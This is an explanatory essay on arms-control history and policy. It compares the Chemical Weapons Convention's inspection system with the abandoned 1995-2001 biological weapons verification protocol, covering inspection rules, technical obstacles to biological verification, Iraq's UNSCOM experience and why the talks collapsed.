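# Why Chemical Weapons Got an Inspectorate and Biological Weapons Did Not: The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Failed Biological Protocol Compared

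## The chemical weapons inspectorate and the one planned for biological weapons

Two treaties forbid states to develop, make or stockpile poison and disease as weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. The CWC has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose staff visit chemical plants and have monitored the destruction of national stockpiles. The BWC has no inspectorate because its members, who negotiated from 1995 to 2001, failed to agree on the biological protocol, a legally binding addition that would have created one. The BWC therefore lacks what diplomats call verification, which means collecting and judging evidence, by agreed procedures, on whether states keep a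 treaty.

Both treaties descend from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states make and store them. When disarmament talks returned to the subject in the late 1960s, Britain proposed separating the two and banning biological weapons first. President Nixon renounced biological and toxin weapons in 1969 and 1970 and backed the British plan, as Rosenberg recounts in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, her June 2001 testimony to a US congressional committee. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty but gave way in 1971. The split affected the wording of the BWC, which doesn't explicitly ban use. According to BWPP, the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the British ambassador Henry Hainworth pressed for such a ban in August 1971, but the United States and the Soviet Union resisted. One worry was that a new ban on the use of biological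 weapons alone would weaken the 1925 protocol when nobody expected a chemical treaty soon.

The BWC offers a member that suspects another of a violation little more than the right to ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Between 1991 and 1993 VEREX, a group of government experts, assessed 21 possible verification measures and found that some of them, in combination, could strengthen the convention (Revill 2023, *Verifying the BWC*). In September 1994 a special conference agreed the mandate for formal negotiations (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). The resulting Ad Hoc Group met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and Biological Arms Control*. From the summer of 1997 its delegates worked on a "rolling text", a running draft with the disputed wording in square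 brackets. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 210-page compromise, the "composite text", three weeks before the session described in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001). The United States rejected the compromise in July, and the talks collapsed the next month.

### What the two treaties forbid

Both treaties use the general-purpose criterion, under which the purpose and quantity of a holding decide whether it is legal, instead of relying on a list of forbidden substances. The CWC treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. It therefore allows a waterworks to keep chlorine but bans artillery shells filled with it. The BWC applies the same test to microbes, other biological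 agents and toxins, and allows only what has a protective, preventive or other peaceful justification.

The criterion covers agents that nobody has yet invented. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), three British academics who supported the protocol, consider this the criterion's great merit in *The Composite Protocol Text*, their detailed reading of the protocol. The criterion also makes the treaties overlap, since both cover toxins, which are poisons of biological origin. It is awkward for inspectors, because finding a substance seldom settles whether anyone has broken the treaty. Both systems do include lists, but these are used to decide what states must declare and where inspectors should look.

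### How chemical inspections work

Every CWC member must first submit declarations, which are formal reports of the sites and activities that the treaty requires it to disclose. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) describes as roughly ordered by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no civilian use, including nerve agents. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, a limit that also governs trade in them, as WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth tier covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their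 equipment is versatile enough to be used for other purposes.

For chemicals below Schedule 1, who must report depends on tonnage. The treaty text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2. *Thresholds*, from India's regulator, the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, lists the higher amounts at which a declared plant becomes open to inspection.

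| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, starred toxic chemicals | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes (30 tonnes for some) | 200 tonnes |

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex Part VII* also requires governments to report national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year, with trade broken down by partner country. One state's reported exports should therefore match another's reported imports, and the OPCW can ask about any gap before sending inspectors.

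The convention is strictest about weapons themselves. A state that owns them must declare its stockpile and production plants, submit a plan for destroying both, and carry it out while inspectors monitor on site. The original deadline was ten years after the treaty took effect, with a possible extension of five. The United States finished destroying the last of the large declared stockpiles in July 2023, and industrial inspections now make up a much larger share of routine work than before.

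At an industrial plant, inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that activities there are consistent with the treaty. Schedule 2 sites get at least 48 hours' notice, and Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants get at least 120 hours. Inspectors can take samples, which they analyse on site where possible. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse it. Laboratories qualify for designation by passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. Using more than one laboratory guards against error and against accusations that one country's chemists fabricated the result.

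Routine inspections cover only the sites that a government has declared. For other sites, the CWC provides for challenge inspections, in which a member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another member state. *Verification Annex Part X*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure and its deadlines. The requesting state names the site, with coordinates to the nearest second if it can, and explains its concern. The head of the OPCW, the Director-General, acknowledges the request within an hour. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives.

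The OPCW's Executive Council, a board of 41 member states, can cancel the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Cancelling requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or at least 31, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it.

The inspected state can still contest the perimeter its accuser drew. It has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the first. The team must reach one of the two perimeters within 36 hours of arrival, and if a further 72 hours of negotiation there produce no agreement, the inspected state's version becomes final. To prevent the site from being emptied unnoticed, the host must start logging vehicles that leave it within 12 hours of the team's arrival. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch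 the exits themselves and may take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside it. The host must give them access to the inside within 108 hours of their arrival.

Managed access rules determine what the team sees there. They let a site protect secrets unrelated to the treaty while inspectors do their work. The host may remove papers from offices, shroud equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. It may let the team pick a random sample of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases it may admit only a single inspector to a room. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors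 look in from the doorway. The treaty requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and to the protection of property rights, but the host may not use those limits to hide a violation.

### What the composite text proposed

Tóth's text followed the same sequence as the CWC: declarations, ordinary visits and investigations on suspicion. It did not provide for supervised destruction, as the CWC did, because the BWC had obliged its members to get rid of their weapons in the 1970s and officially no stockpiles existed. Each state would instead have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date it became bound by the BWC, along with its defensive work over the ten years before the protocol took effect.

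Tonnage thresholds make little sense for organisms that multiply, so the protocol would have based annual declarations on the kind of facility and the work done there. According to Pearson and colleagues, states would have declared their biological defence programmes, all laboratories at the maximum containment level, and high-containment laboratories of more than 100 square metres if these produced vaccines or genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list. They would also have declared certain plant-disease laboratories, specified work with listed agents, and producers of vaccines and some other microbial products. Several European governments expected to declare only tens of facilities each, whereas Britain alone had declared more than 550 plants at over 150 sites under the CWC.

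The draft biological protocol contained important exemptions. A state would have summarised its whole biodefence programme, but smaller defence facilities would not have had to file their own declarations, as Brugger explains in *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, a summary for the Arms Control Association's journal. Plants making drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt from visits at least until the first review conference. The text was stricter than the CWC about late declarations, however. A state more than a year late with its initial declarations would have lost access to those of other states, and could also have lost its vote and its eligibility for the council.

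The ordinary check on a declaration was the "randomly selected transparency visit". The planned organisation could make at most 120 visits of all kinds a year, and between half and three quarters of them had to be of this type. A country's chance of being visited rose with the number of facilities it declared, up to a limit of seven visits a year. Even at that maximum rate and with no site drawn twice, visiting every site in a country with fifty eligible sites would have taken more than seven years. The host would get 14 days' notice and decide how much access the visiting team had. The team would have no more than four people and bring instant cameras that only the host could operate. Rosenberg, who led a Federation of American Scientists working group and wanted the protocol adopted, listed the long notice and the host's control among its weaknesses. Inspectors could not take samples on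 visits. She counted this restriction among the text's safeguards for confidential information, and it suited the American biotechnology industry.

If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the text provided for letters, then meetings, and finally a clarification visit. The Director-General could suggest that the state offer a visit. If it did not do so within 21 days, the Executive Council could vote to impose one. Brugger gives the notice period for an imposed visit as seven days, while Rosenberg's testimony gives two weeks for every kind of visit. The CWC does not spell out an equivalent procedure in such detail. This procedure was probably the most useful thing the biological negotiators added, because it offered a way to deal with a questionable declaration without accusing anyone of making weapons.

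An outright accusation would have led to an investigation, the protocol's term for what the CWC calls a challenge inspection. A facility investigation would examine a particular site. A field investigation would go to an area where someone had allegedly used biological weapons or where an outbreak of disease looked suspicious. The further a request reached into another country's affairs, the easier it was to block. If a state reported an attack on its own territory, the investigation would go ahead unless three quarters of the council members voting opposed it. Blocking an investigation of a suspicious outbreak at home would take two thirds, and blocking one of alleged use in another country would take a simple majority. Investigations of outbreaks in another country, and all facility investigations, would need a majority in favour to go ahead.

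That last rule reverses the CWC's. With all 51 members of the planned council voting, an accuser would have needed 26 votes to get inspectors into a suspect laboratory. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote against it. Pearson and colleagues consider the difference tolerable because the planned council could still order an investigation whenever it chose. Rosenberg also defends the simple majority, citing a study by her federation that found it the best way to screen out ill-founded requests without weakening the threat of inspection. Both arguments assume that the council would vote on the evidence, but a state with enough friends on the council could have blocked an investigation more easily under the protocol than under the CWC.

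Once approved, a facility investigation would have resembled one under the CWC, with 12 hours' notice, managed access, and 84 hours on site. According to Brugger, the protocol's 108-hour limit for granting access ran from notification, while the CWC's runs from the team's arrival, so the protocol's deadline would have come at least 12 hours sooner. But the inspected state would have had an explicit right to make the final decision on access, and it could have refused all sampling.

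| Element | CWC | Composite text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons stockpiles | Declared, then destroyed under inspection | Past programmes declared | Dropped |
| Late declarations | No set penalty | Loss of information, then of rights | Added |
| Ordinary checks on site | 48 or 120 hours' notice for most plants; sampling possible | 14 days' notice; no sampling | Weakened |
| Doubts about a declaration | Consultation, with little set procedure | Clarification visit, which the council can impose | Added |
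| Inspection of a suspect site | Proceeds unless three quarters of the council object | Needs a majority of those voting | Weakened |
| Final say on access | Negotiated, with a duty to allow as much as possible | Negotiated, but the host decides | Weakened |
| Length of such an inspection | 84 hours | 84 hours | Copied |
| Team size for such an inspection | Set case by case | At most 25 | Weakened |
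| Governing bodies | Conference, council of 41, secretariat | Conference, council of 51, secretariat | Copied |

Pearson and colleagues judge that, stockpiles aside, the two systems have the same basic architecture, and they are right about the structure. But the biological inspectors would have had weaker powers once they arrived at a site. The organisation's purpose also narrowed during the negotiations. In *Article IX*, Kenyon, Pearson and Sims compared the October 1999 rolling text with the CWC and found that the sentence establishing the new body no longer mentioned "international verification of compliance". That phrase had appeared in the 1997 draft, though only in square brackets, and was dropped during 1998.

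### Staff and money

The planned Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons would have been based in The Hague or Geneva. Revill, drawing on an interview Tóth gave in 2000, writes that it would have had about 250 staff, carried out roughly 100 visits and inspections a year, and cost about $30 million annually. That cost is equivalent to $53 million in 2023 prices.

The OPCW's regular budget for 2023 was $81.2 million, of which $32.4 million went on verification and inspections, including 162 inspections of chemical facilities. The biological body would therefore have cost about two thirds as much as the chemical one does, a considerable sum for an organisation with no stockpiles to monitor. In 2023 the BWC had only a support unit of four people. The unit and the year's meetings together cost about $2.1 million, one thirty-eighth of the OPCW's budget.

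More recent figures for the OPCW show little growth. In a budget decision published in November 2025, the member states approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The preliminary figure for 2027 is slightly lower, at €82.0 million. In the same decision, the member states provided for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, and called on 32 states to pay their arrears. India (2025) noted that the OPCW carried out 241 inspections annually before the COVID-19 pandemic and urged the other members to keep to that number.

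## Why biological weapons are harder to inspect for

The negotiators of the biological protocol borrowed the CWC's structure, but parts of it depend on physical facts about chemical weapons that don't hold for microbes. In January 1998, near the middle of the talks, the American arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker compared the two kinds of weapon in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Six of the differences he listed directly affect inspection, and each makes a tool that the OPCW uses less effective for biological weapons.

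| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | CWC tool weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters in war | 80 to 1,000 tonnes | Kilograms to tens of kilograms | Reporting thresholds |
| Production plant | Fairly large industrial site | Possibly one small building | Routine inspection |
| Raw materials | Limited number of precursors | None used only for weapons | Schedules, material accounting |
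| Stockpiles | Usually necessary | Production on demand possible | Stockpile declarations and supervised destruction |
| Peaceful uses of the agents | Very small amounts | Sometimes large amounts, as in vaccine making | Routine inspection |
| Traces | Distinctive residues | May match microbes already present in nature | Sampling |

### Amounts, plants and materials

A militarily significant quantity is an amount large enough to matter in war, so inspectors must be able to detect it. The chemical quantities, 80 to 1,000 tonnes, are 8,000 to 100,000 times larger than 10 kilograms of a biological agent, a round figure from within Tucker's range. Even 80 tonnes against 50 kilograms, a comparison that makes the biological inspectors' task look easier, gives a ratio of 1,600 to 1.

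The CWC's reporting thresholds work because chemical weapons are needed in large quantities. The one-tonne threshold for Schedule 2 precursors is an eightieth of the smallest militarily significant quantity, so any one plant can leave only a comparatively small amount undeclared. If 10 kilograms of a biological agent is militarily significant, the same ratio would put the threshold at 125 grams. Some vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes in far larger amounts, so they would have to report, and inspectors would learn little about anyone's purpose.

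Routine inspection covers only declared sites, so the size of a plant matters. A government would struggle to leave a large chemical works off its list without anyone noticing, but it could more easily omit a small biological plant. Tucker thought that outsiders would rarely detect a secret biological plant without a human source such as a defector or a spy, and such information arrives by chance.

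Biological raw materials are also harder to account for. Makers of chemical weapons draw on a limited number of precursors, and the amount they use is proportional to the amount of agent they produce. The OPCW can therefore list the chemicals and check whether the quantities that enter a country or plant match those that leave or remain, a method called material accounting. In biology the starting materials are widely available and have many peaceful uses, and a small culture can yield a large one, so there is no stable ratio of input to output to check. Revill, writing 25 years after Tucker, also concludes that the accounting methods of the chemical and nuclear treaties don't transfer to biological weapons.

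A state also does not need to keep a biological stockpile if it can produce an agent when it wants one. The CWC's strictest rules, which cover declared stockpiles, would then have nothing to apply to. For years, the violation may consist of a plan and some spare production capacity, and inspectors who visited during that time might see only a working vaccine plant.

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for because the weapon and the legitimate product can start from the same organism. A nerve agent found at an undeclared plant would need to be explained, but a vaccine plant may handle a dangerous microbe as part of its ordinary work. The breadth of legitimate industry is a weaker argument, since dual-use chemical plants, meaning those usable for both peaceful and hostile purposes, also exist all over the world, and the CWC's negotiators still wrote inspection rules for them. The number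 of sites can't explain why the biological talks failed, especially since European governments expected to declare far fewer sites under the protocol than under the CWC.

Sampling is also harder for biological weapons, for a related reason. Nerve and blister agents break down into distinctive products that can persist for weeks and that standard laboratory methods identify reliably. Anthrax bacteria, by contrast, occur naturally at low concentrations in some places, so a positive test might only reflect bacteria in the local soil. The tests of the 1990s also required inspectors to know in advance which agent to look for. Tucker still considered on-site sampling workable if inspectors took control samples and checked the results against interviews, production records and their own observations.

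### Why inspectors have to judge purpose

Numerical limits fail for living organisms, even if everyone agrees on the number, because organisms reproduce. A culture that doubles ten times becomes about a thousand times larger, whereas a chemical stockpile grows only if somebody makes more. A state could hold less than the limit on the day of an inspection and exceed it soon afterwards without acquiring anything new. A limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent much medical research.

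Russia proposed quantitative limits anyway. Zelicoff, a former US delegate to the talks who opposed Tóth's text, dismisses them as meaningless in *An Impractical Protocol* (2001) and thinks Russia had its own reasons for wanting them. Tucker, who wanted a protocol, also judged such limits unfeasible, whether for a whole country or a single facility. The objection is weaker for toxins, which don't reproduce once separated from the organism that makes them. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on the CWC's Schedule 1 and fall under its one-tonne limit.

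If the amount of an agent settles so little, inspectors have to ask what the agent is for. Britain made this argument to the Ad Hoc Group in July 1995, in a paper quoted at length in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson 1997). The British paper dismissed "bean counting" of dual-use agents and equipment and asked inspectors to judge whether a site's account of itself was consistent and plausible. For example, inspectors could check whether the equipment suits the stated product and whether the staff's description of the work matches the records.

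Revill lists signs that apply to whole countries, adapted from a later British paper. They include secretive laboratories that publish nothing, clandestine purchases of dual-use equipment, military training in the use of biological weapons, and repeated refusals to answer other states' questions. Few of these prove anything alone. He expects the evidence will often fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, leaving governments to make a political judgement. The general-purpose criterion requires the CWC's inspectors to consider purpose too, but they usually begin with a measurement that both sides accept. Without one, an accused state can dispute the finding much more easily, and its friends are more likely to believe its denials.

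### What a single visit can establish

Some invented figures illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that 1 declared site in 100 is violating the BWC, and that visiting inspectors flag half of the violators and a tenth of the compliant sites as suspicious. If they visit 1,000 sites, they will flag 5 of the 10 violators and 99 of the 990 compliant sites, so about 5% of the flagged sites (5 out of 104) will be violators. The 896 sites that pass will include the other 5 violators, so passing a visit lowers the probability that a site is in violation only from 1% to about 0.6%.

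The US delegation wanted measures with at least an even chance of identifying a violation before anyone could use the weapons. The hypothetical inspectors have an even chance of detecting a violation at each site they visit, yet about 19 of every 20 sites they flag are innocent, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. And if governments treated a clean visit as proof of compliance, they would wrongly clear half of the violators.

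Contributors to the Arms Control Association's journal raised the first of these worries about Tóth's text. They thought it offered no robust protection against deliberate violation and might arouse suspicion among states that were complying with the treaty. They found it "an uncomfortably close question" whether the text would do more good than harm, but supported it on condition that members strengthened the transparency rules reasonably soon.

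The result depends heavily on how much suspicion there already was. If a defector's report had already put the probability of guilt at 50%, an adverse finding by the same inspectors would raise it to 83%, and a clean finding would lower it to 36%. This supports the American preference for investigating specific allegations over visiting sites at random, although somebody must first supply a reason for suspicion.

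Supporters of visits had two replies. The first was that inspectors can combine several measures. In the invented example, a site that also failed a second check with the same error rates would have a 20% probability of guilt, and one that failed all three checks would have a 56% probability. These figures assume that the checks' errors are independent. Interviews and purchase records may be wrong for different reasons, but two examinations of the same ambiguous equipment will probably produce the same error.

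The other reply was that visits would deter violators. In a 1996 paper that Pearson quotes, the European Union conceded that a visit was unlikely to uncover concrete evidence of weapons work. But it expected the possibility of a visit to keep violators away from declared sites, which would otherwise give them legitimate cover, equipment and expertise. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, for the same view. MacEachin thought a violator would ideally use a commercial plant as cover, but wouldn't risk it if the plant had to be declared.

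In the earlier example of a country with fifty eligible sites, visited at the composite text's maximum rate of seven a year, any one site would have had a 14% chance of a visit in a given year. If inspectors flagged half of the violators they visited, a guilty site would have had a 7% chance of being flagged each year and roughly an even chance over ten years. That might deter a cautious government, but a determined one would accept the inconvenience of moving the work to an undeclared site, where random visits could not reach it. Tucker therefore wanted visits tied to challenge inspections, so that a violator would risk a visit by declaring a plant and exposure by hiding it. This would work only if other states were willing to demand an inspection and able to get one approved.

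### What VEREX and the practice visits found

VEREX had examined the value of combined measures before the protocol talks began. Its experts, chaired by Tóth, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Of their 21 measures, twelve were off-site, such as declarations, satellite images and the monitoring of scientific publications, and nine were on-site, such as interviews, audits and sampling. The experts assessed each measure against six criteria, including the quality of its information, its ability to distinguish banned from permitted work, its cost, and its effect on research and commercial secrets.

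VEREX, formally the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, judged in its *Report* (1993) that no single measure could reliably separate prohibited from permitted activity. It rated the chance of detecting a violation by satellite as low, because microbiological work has no distinctive outward appearance. Samples from outside a site's boundary carried a high risk of both false positives and false negatives.

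The experts also tested five sample combinations of measures to see whether they achieved more together than the sum of their separate effects. Some did, but in others the measures' weaknesses compounded each other, as would be expected if their errors were related. Declarations were the measure the experts most often wanted to combine with another. Although their conclusion was favourable, the experts never estimated how often any combination would catch a violator, and their mandate didn't extend to designing a verification system. Their findings justified opening negotiations but couldn't show that the outcome would work.

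Several governments later held trial visits. In 1996 British and Brazilian officials reported on a joint exercise at the Instituto Butantan, a research institute and vaccine maker in São Paulo. According to Pearson, the visitors found that the VEREX on-site measures "worked exceptionally well in combination". The visitors could discuss the site's declaration with its staff and correct mistakes. Even in a short time they came to understand the work much better, without harming commercial interests. A Canadian team that visited a defence laboratory found that cross-checking data was the best way to clear up apparent discrepancies. Australian inspectors at a biotechnology company examined a random selection of production records and concluded that routine inspections would deter violations.

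By 2001 countries other than the United States had reported 12 trial visits to the negotiators, and Rosenberg writes that all 12 found such visits useful. The United States got different results from the mock inspections it staged between 1994 and 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites, using inspectors who knew nothing about the site beforehand. Zelicoff reports that only investigations of alleged use could confirm or rule out a violation, and that after the more general visits, inspectors had less confidence in legal sites than before they arrived. He gives three reasons: legitimate production looks much like weapons production, laboratories seldom keep central records of their organisms and so make innocent errors in declarations, and working practices vary widely between sites.

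The American method was the more demanding test because the inspectors came without prior knowledge of the site. But its results are harder to assess because the United States never submitted an official report to the negotiations. Zelicoff himself complains that a White House staffer held the findings back until late in the talks. The other trials are better documented, but most came from governments that wanted a protocol, and they took place at cooperative sites. They could show how much visitors learned and whether secrets stayed safe, but not how often visitors would catch cheating.

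Both sets of results may be right. An incomplete inventory looks suspicious to an inspector who doesn't know the site, but it often has an innocent explanation that staff can give when asked. If so, the false alarm rate depends considerably on the time allowed for questions, which favours the slower clarification procedure in Tóth's text over a quick tour. In 2004, CSIS, a Washington think tank, was still working with American industry scientists and managers on plans for trial inspections (CSIS 2004).

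### What UN inspectors found and missed in Iraq

The hardest test of biological inspection took place outside the BWC. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its inspectors could go anywhere without notice and demand any document. No treaty gives inspectors such powers, and the Iraqi government accepted them only after losing the war.

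Iraq denied for more than four years that it had had an offensive biological programme. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2014) credits UNSCOM's inspections with forcing Iraq to admit to the programme on 1 July 1995. Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected that August, and Iraq then disclosed more. According to MIT Technology Review, Iraq acknowledged during 1995 that it had filled at least 166 bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the war. This sequence supports Tucker's point about human sources, though the inspectors had obtained the first admission without Kamel.

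Rosenberg writes that the inspectors quickly recognised when a site didn't fit its stated purpose and knew which questions to ask, but hard proof took much longer. Trade information also helped them, even though strict material accounting doesn't work for microbes. Inspectors can question an import that makes no sense for a country's hospitals or industry even if they can't exactly balance inputs and outputs.

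UNSCOM also ran a long-term monitoring system in Iraq. According to Pearson, it covered 86 biological sites in 1997, and inspectors had visited them more than 150 times in six months. That was more than twice the rate that Tóth's text would have allowed for the whole world. Even so, inspectors kept finding dual-use equipment at sites that the Iraqi government should have declared.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. VERTIC's *Verification and monitoring of human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins*, a programme description by a London organisation that works on treaty verification, holds that Iraq showed the inspection techniques work. Zelicoff points out that each head of UNSCOM regretted how much of Iraq's programme the inspections had missed. The inspectors' later suspicions complicate both readings. In the late 1990s they thought Iraq might still be hiding anthrax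 and filled warheads. This was reasonable, since Iraq had lied for years and obstructed inspectors, but it proved wrong when the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no such stockpile.

Iraq therefore illustrates both errors in the invented calculation. Inspectors spent years among the remains of a real programme before Iraq admitted to it, and later they couldn't clear Iraq even though it no longer had the weapons. An article in the Arms Control Association's journal, written after the Survey Group reported, warned against expecting too much of inspections or taking false comfort from them. The biological protocol's inspectors would have had far weaker powers than UNSCOM's, so they could hardly have expected to do better against a government equally determined to deceive them.

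### Better instruments and a larger field

Some of the technical objections of the 1990s have since weakened. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, reviewed VEREX's measures and found many of them much improved. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of all the organisms in a sample, can identify a microbe that nobody thought to look for. That removes one of the main difficulties Tucker identified with sampling, but sequencing doesn't show why the microbe is there. The composite text's ban on sampling would also have prevented inspectors from using it on ordinary visits.

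Microbial forensics has advanced as well. Investigators compare a microbe's genetic and other characteristics with reference collections to trace its origin, as American authorities did after the anthrax letters of 2001. The method is most useful after an attack or a suspicious outbreak. Revill and colleagues add that states would have to test it rigorously before relying on it in a treaty dispute.

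Commercial satellite images now show details of about 30 centimetres, compared with 5 to 10 metres in the early 1990s. This helps with biology less than those figures suggest because, as VEREX complained, there is little to see from above, and a sharper image still shows only the outside of a laboratory. Satellites are more useful alongside other open data, such as scientific publications, trade statistics and ship movements. OPCW investigators in Syria have already used videos from social media to supplement traditional evidence. These sources are also fairly independent of one another, as the combination argument requires. Revill and colleagues still caution against expecting much where the activity is small and the country is distrusted.

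There is also far more biology to monitor now. Revill reported in 2023 that 51 laboratories at the maximum containment level were operating, 3 were under construction and 15 were planned, across 27 countries. About half of those operating were smaller than a tennis court. An inspectorate could keep track of that many, but it would have more difficulty with the thousands of less specialised laboratories and companies, and with changes in how they work. Researchers can now order DNA made from a digital file, so export controls on physical samples are less effective than they were. Some companies run automated laboratories for distant customers. Modern plants can also switch quickly between products, so inspectors can learn less from a visit about what a plant was making a month earlier.

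Revill and colleagues think that producing a biological weapon capable of mass casualties probably still takes specialist knowledge and considerable time and money. A state programme on that scale needs staff, suppliers and budgets, and inspectors can ask more about these than about the microbes.

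## Why governments accepted chemical inspections but not biological ones

Governments knew about most of these technical difficulties when they opened the protocol talks in 1995, and nearly all the delegations still wanted a treaty in July 2001, so the difficulties alone can't explain why the talks collapsed. The CWC's negotiators had also faced dual-use factories, nervous companies and Soviet secrecy, but they negotiated at a better time and had weapons to bargain with.

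### Timing and what there was to trade

The chemical talks made slow progress in Geneva through most of the 1980s. Then, in 1987, the Soviet Union accepted compulsory challenge inspections, and in 1990 it and the United States agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Revill and colleagues write that the end of the Cold War and the 1991 Gulf War accelerated the negotiations, which produced an agreed text in 1992.

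The biological talks began too late to benefit as much. At the BWC's 1991 review conference the United States blocked formal negotiations, arguing that no international system could verify the treaty, and accepted only the VEREX study. Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the US delegation from 1995 until February 2001, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the Clinton administration shared these doubts but thought greater openness might still deter violators. Clinton told the United Nations in 1996 that negotiators should aim to finish by 1998 (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001). The negotiators missed that date by years, and Tóth's text reached a new administration that Rosenberg considered hostile to arms treaties on principle.

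The protocol might not have fared better if its text had been finished under Clinton. Colin Powell, the new Secretary of State, said that Clinton's officials would probably have reached the same conclusion as Bush's. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, replied that they would have "embraced" the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report both claims in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Each speaker was defending an administration, and the Clinton team's record, described below, only partly supports Harris's claim.

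The chemical negotiators also had more to exchange. Several states had admitted owning chemical weapons and the factories that made them. A government that opened its industry to inspectors could therefore expect to see its rivals' arsenals destroyed under supervision. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy the whole American stockpile and give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect.

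No government declared a stockpile in the biological talks, because doing so would have meant admitting to a violation of the BWC. Delegations could therefore offer only information and access, and the United States, with the largest biodefence programme and biotechnology industry, had the most of both to give. Many developing countries wanted technology in return, which made export controls a central issue in the protocol talks.

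### Chemical firms and drug firms

Chemical companies helped write the CWC's rules for protecting confidential information and could object to a rule while governments could still change it. The United States and many other countries also held trial inspections during the negotiations. Rosenberg cites both the companies' involvement and the trials in arguing that the biological negotiators had plenty of experience to draw on.

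Nikita Smidovich, a former UNSCOM official, gave another reason in a 2021 interview that Revill and colleagues quote. He thought the United States could accept the CWC partly because the chemical industry felt "historical guilt" about its involvement with chemical weapons. This didn't apply to the companies that the biological protocol would have affected, and they never accepted intrusive inspections, especially routine ones. Guilt is hard to measure, but it would help to explain why the chemical industry negotiated over the terms of inspection instead of resisting it altogether.

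American drug and biotechnology firms worried most about their proprietary microbial strains. Mahley, the head of the US delegation, added that a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal what makes its production efficient. A company that hid such things from visitors might look guilty. Pearson and colleagues compared the protocol's limit of seven random visits a year with the roughly 22,000 inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration carried out annually. The comparison addresses the complaint about the burden on companies, but not the fear of losing secrets, since FDA inspectors work for the American government and the protocol's inspectors would not have.

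Two other facts are harder to reconcile with the American position. Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that CWC inspections had not compromised trade or military secrets, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection under a biological protocol. European drug companies, many of them part of the same multinationals as the American ones, also helped their governments develop policies in favour of the protocol. Rosenberg accuses US officials of encouraging industry's complaints and using them to shield the government's own concerns. At a July 2001 press conference (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. The European example suggests that governments had considerable influence over how their companies reacted.

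### The mandate of 1994

The special conference of September 1994 decided by consensus, so any mandate it agreed on had to include something each bloc wanted.

| Part of the mandate | Main supporters | What they wanted | What Tóth's text gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures to promote compliance | Western Group | Declarations, visits, investigations | All three, in weakened form |
| Confidence-building measures | Western Group | Fuller exchange of information | Compulsory declarations |
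| Definitions and objective criteria | Russia | Fixed meanings for the BWC's terms; permitted quantities | Mostly the BWC's own wording |
| Peaceful cooperation under Article X of the BWC | Non-Aligned Movement | Aid, technology, an end to the Australia Group | A cooperation committee and transfer guidelines |

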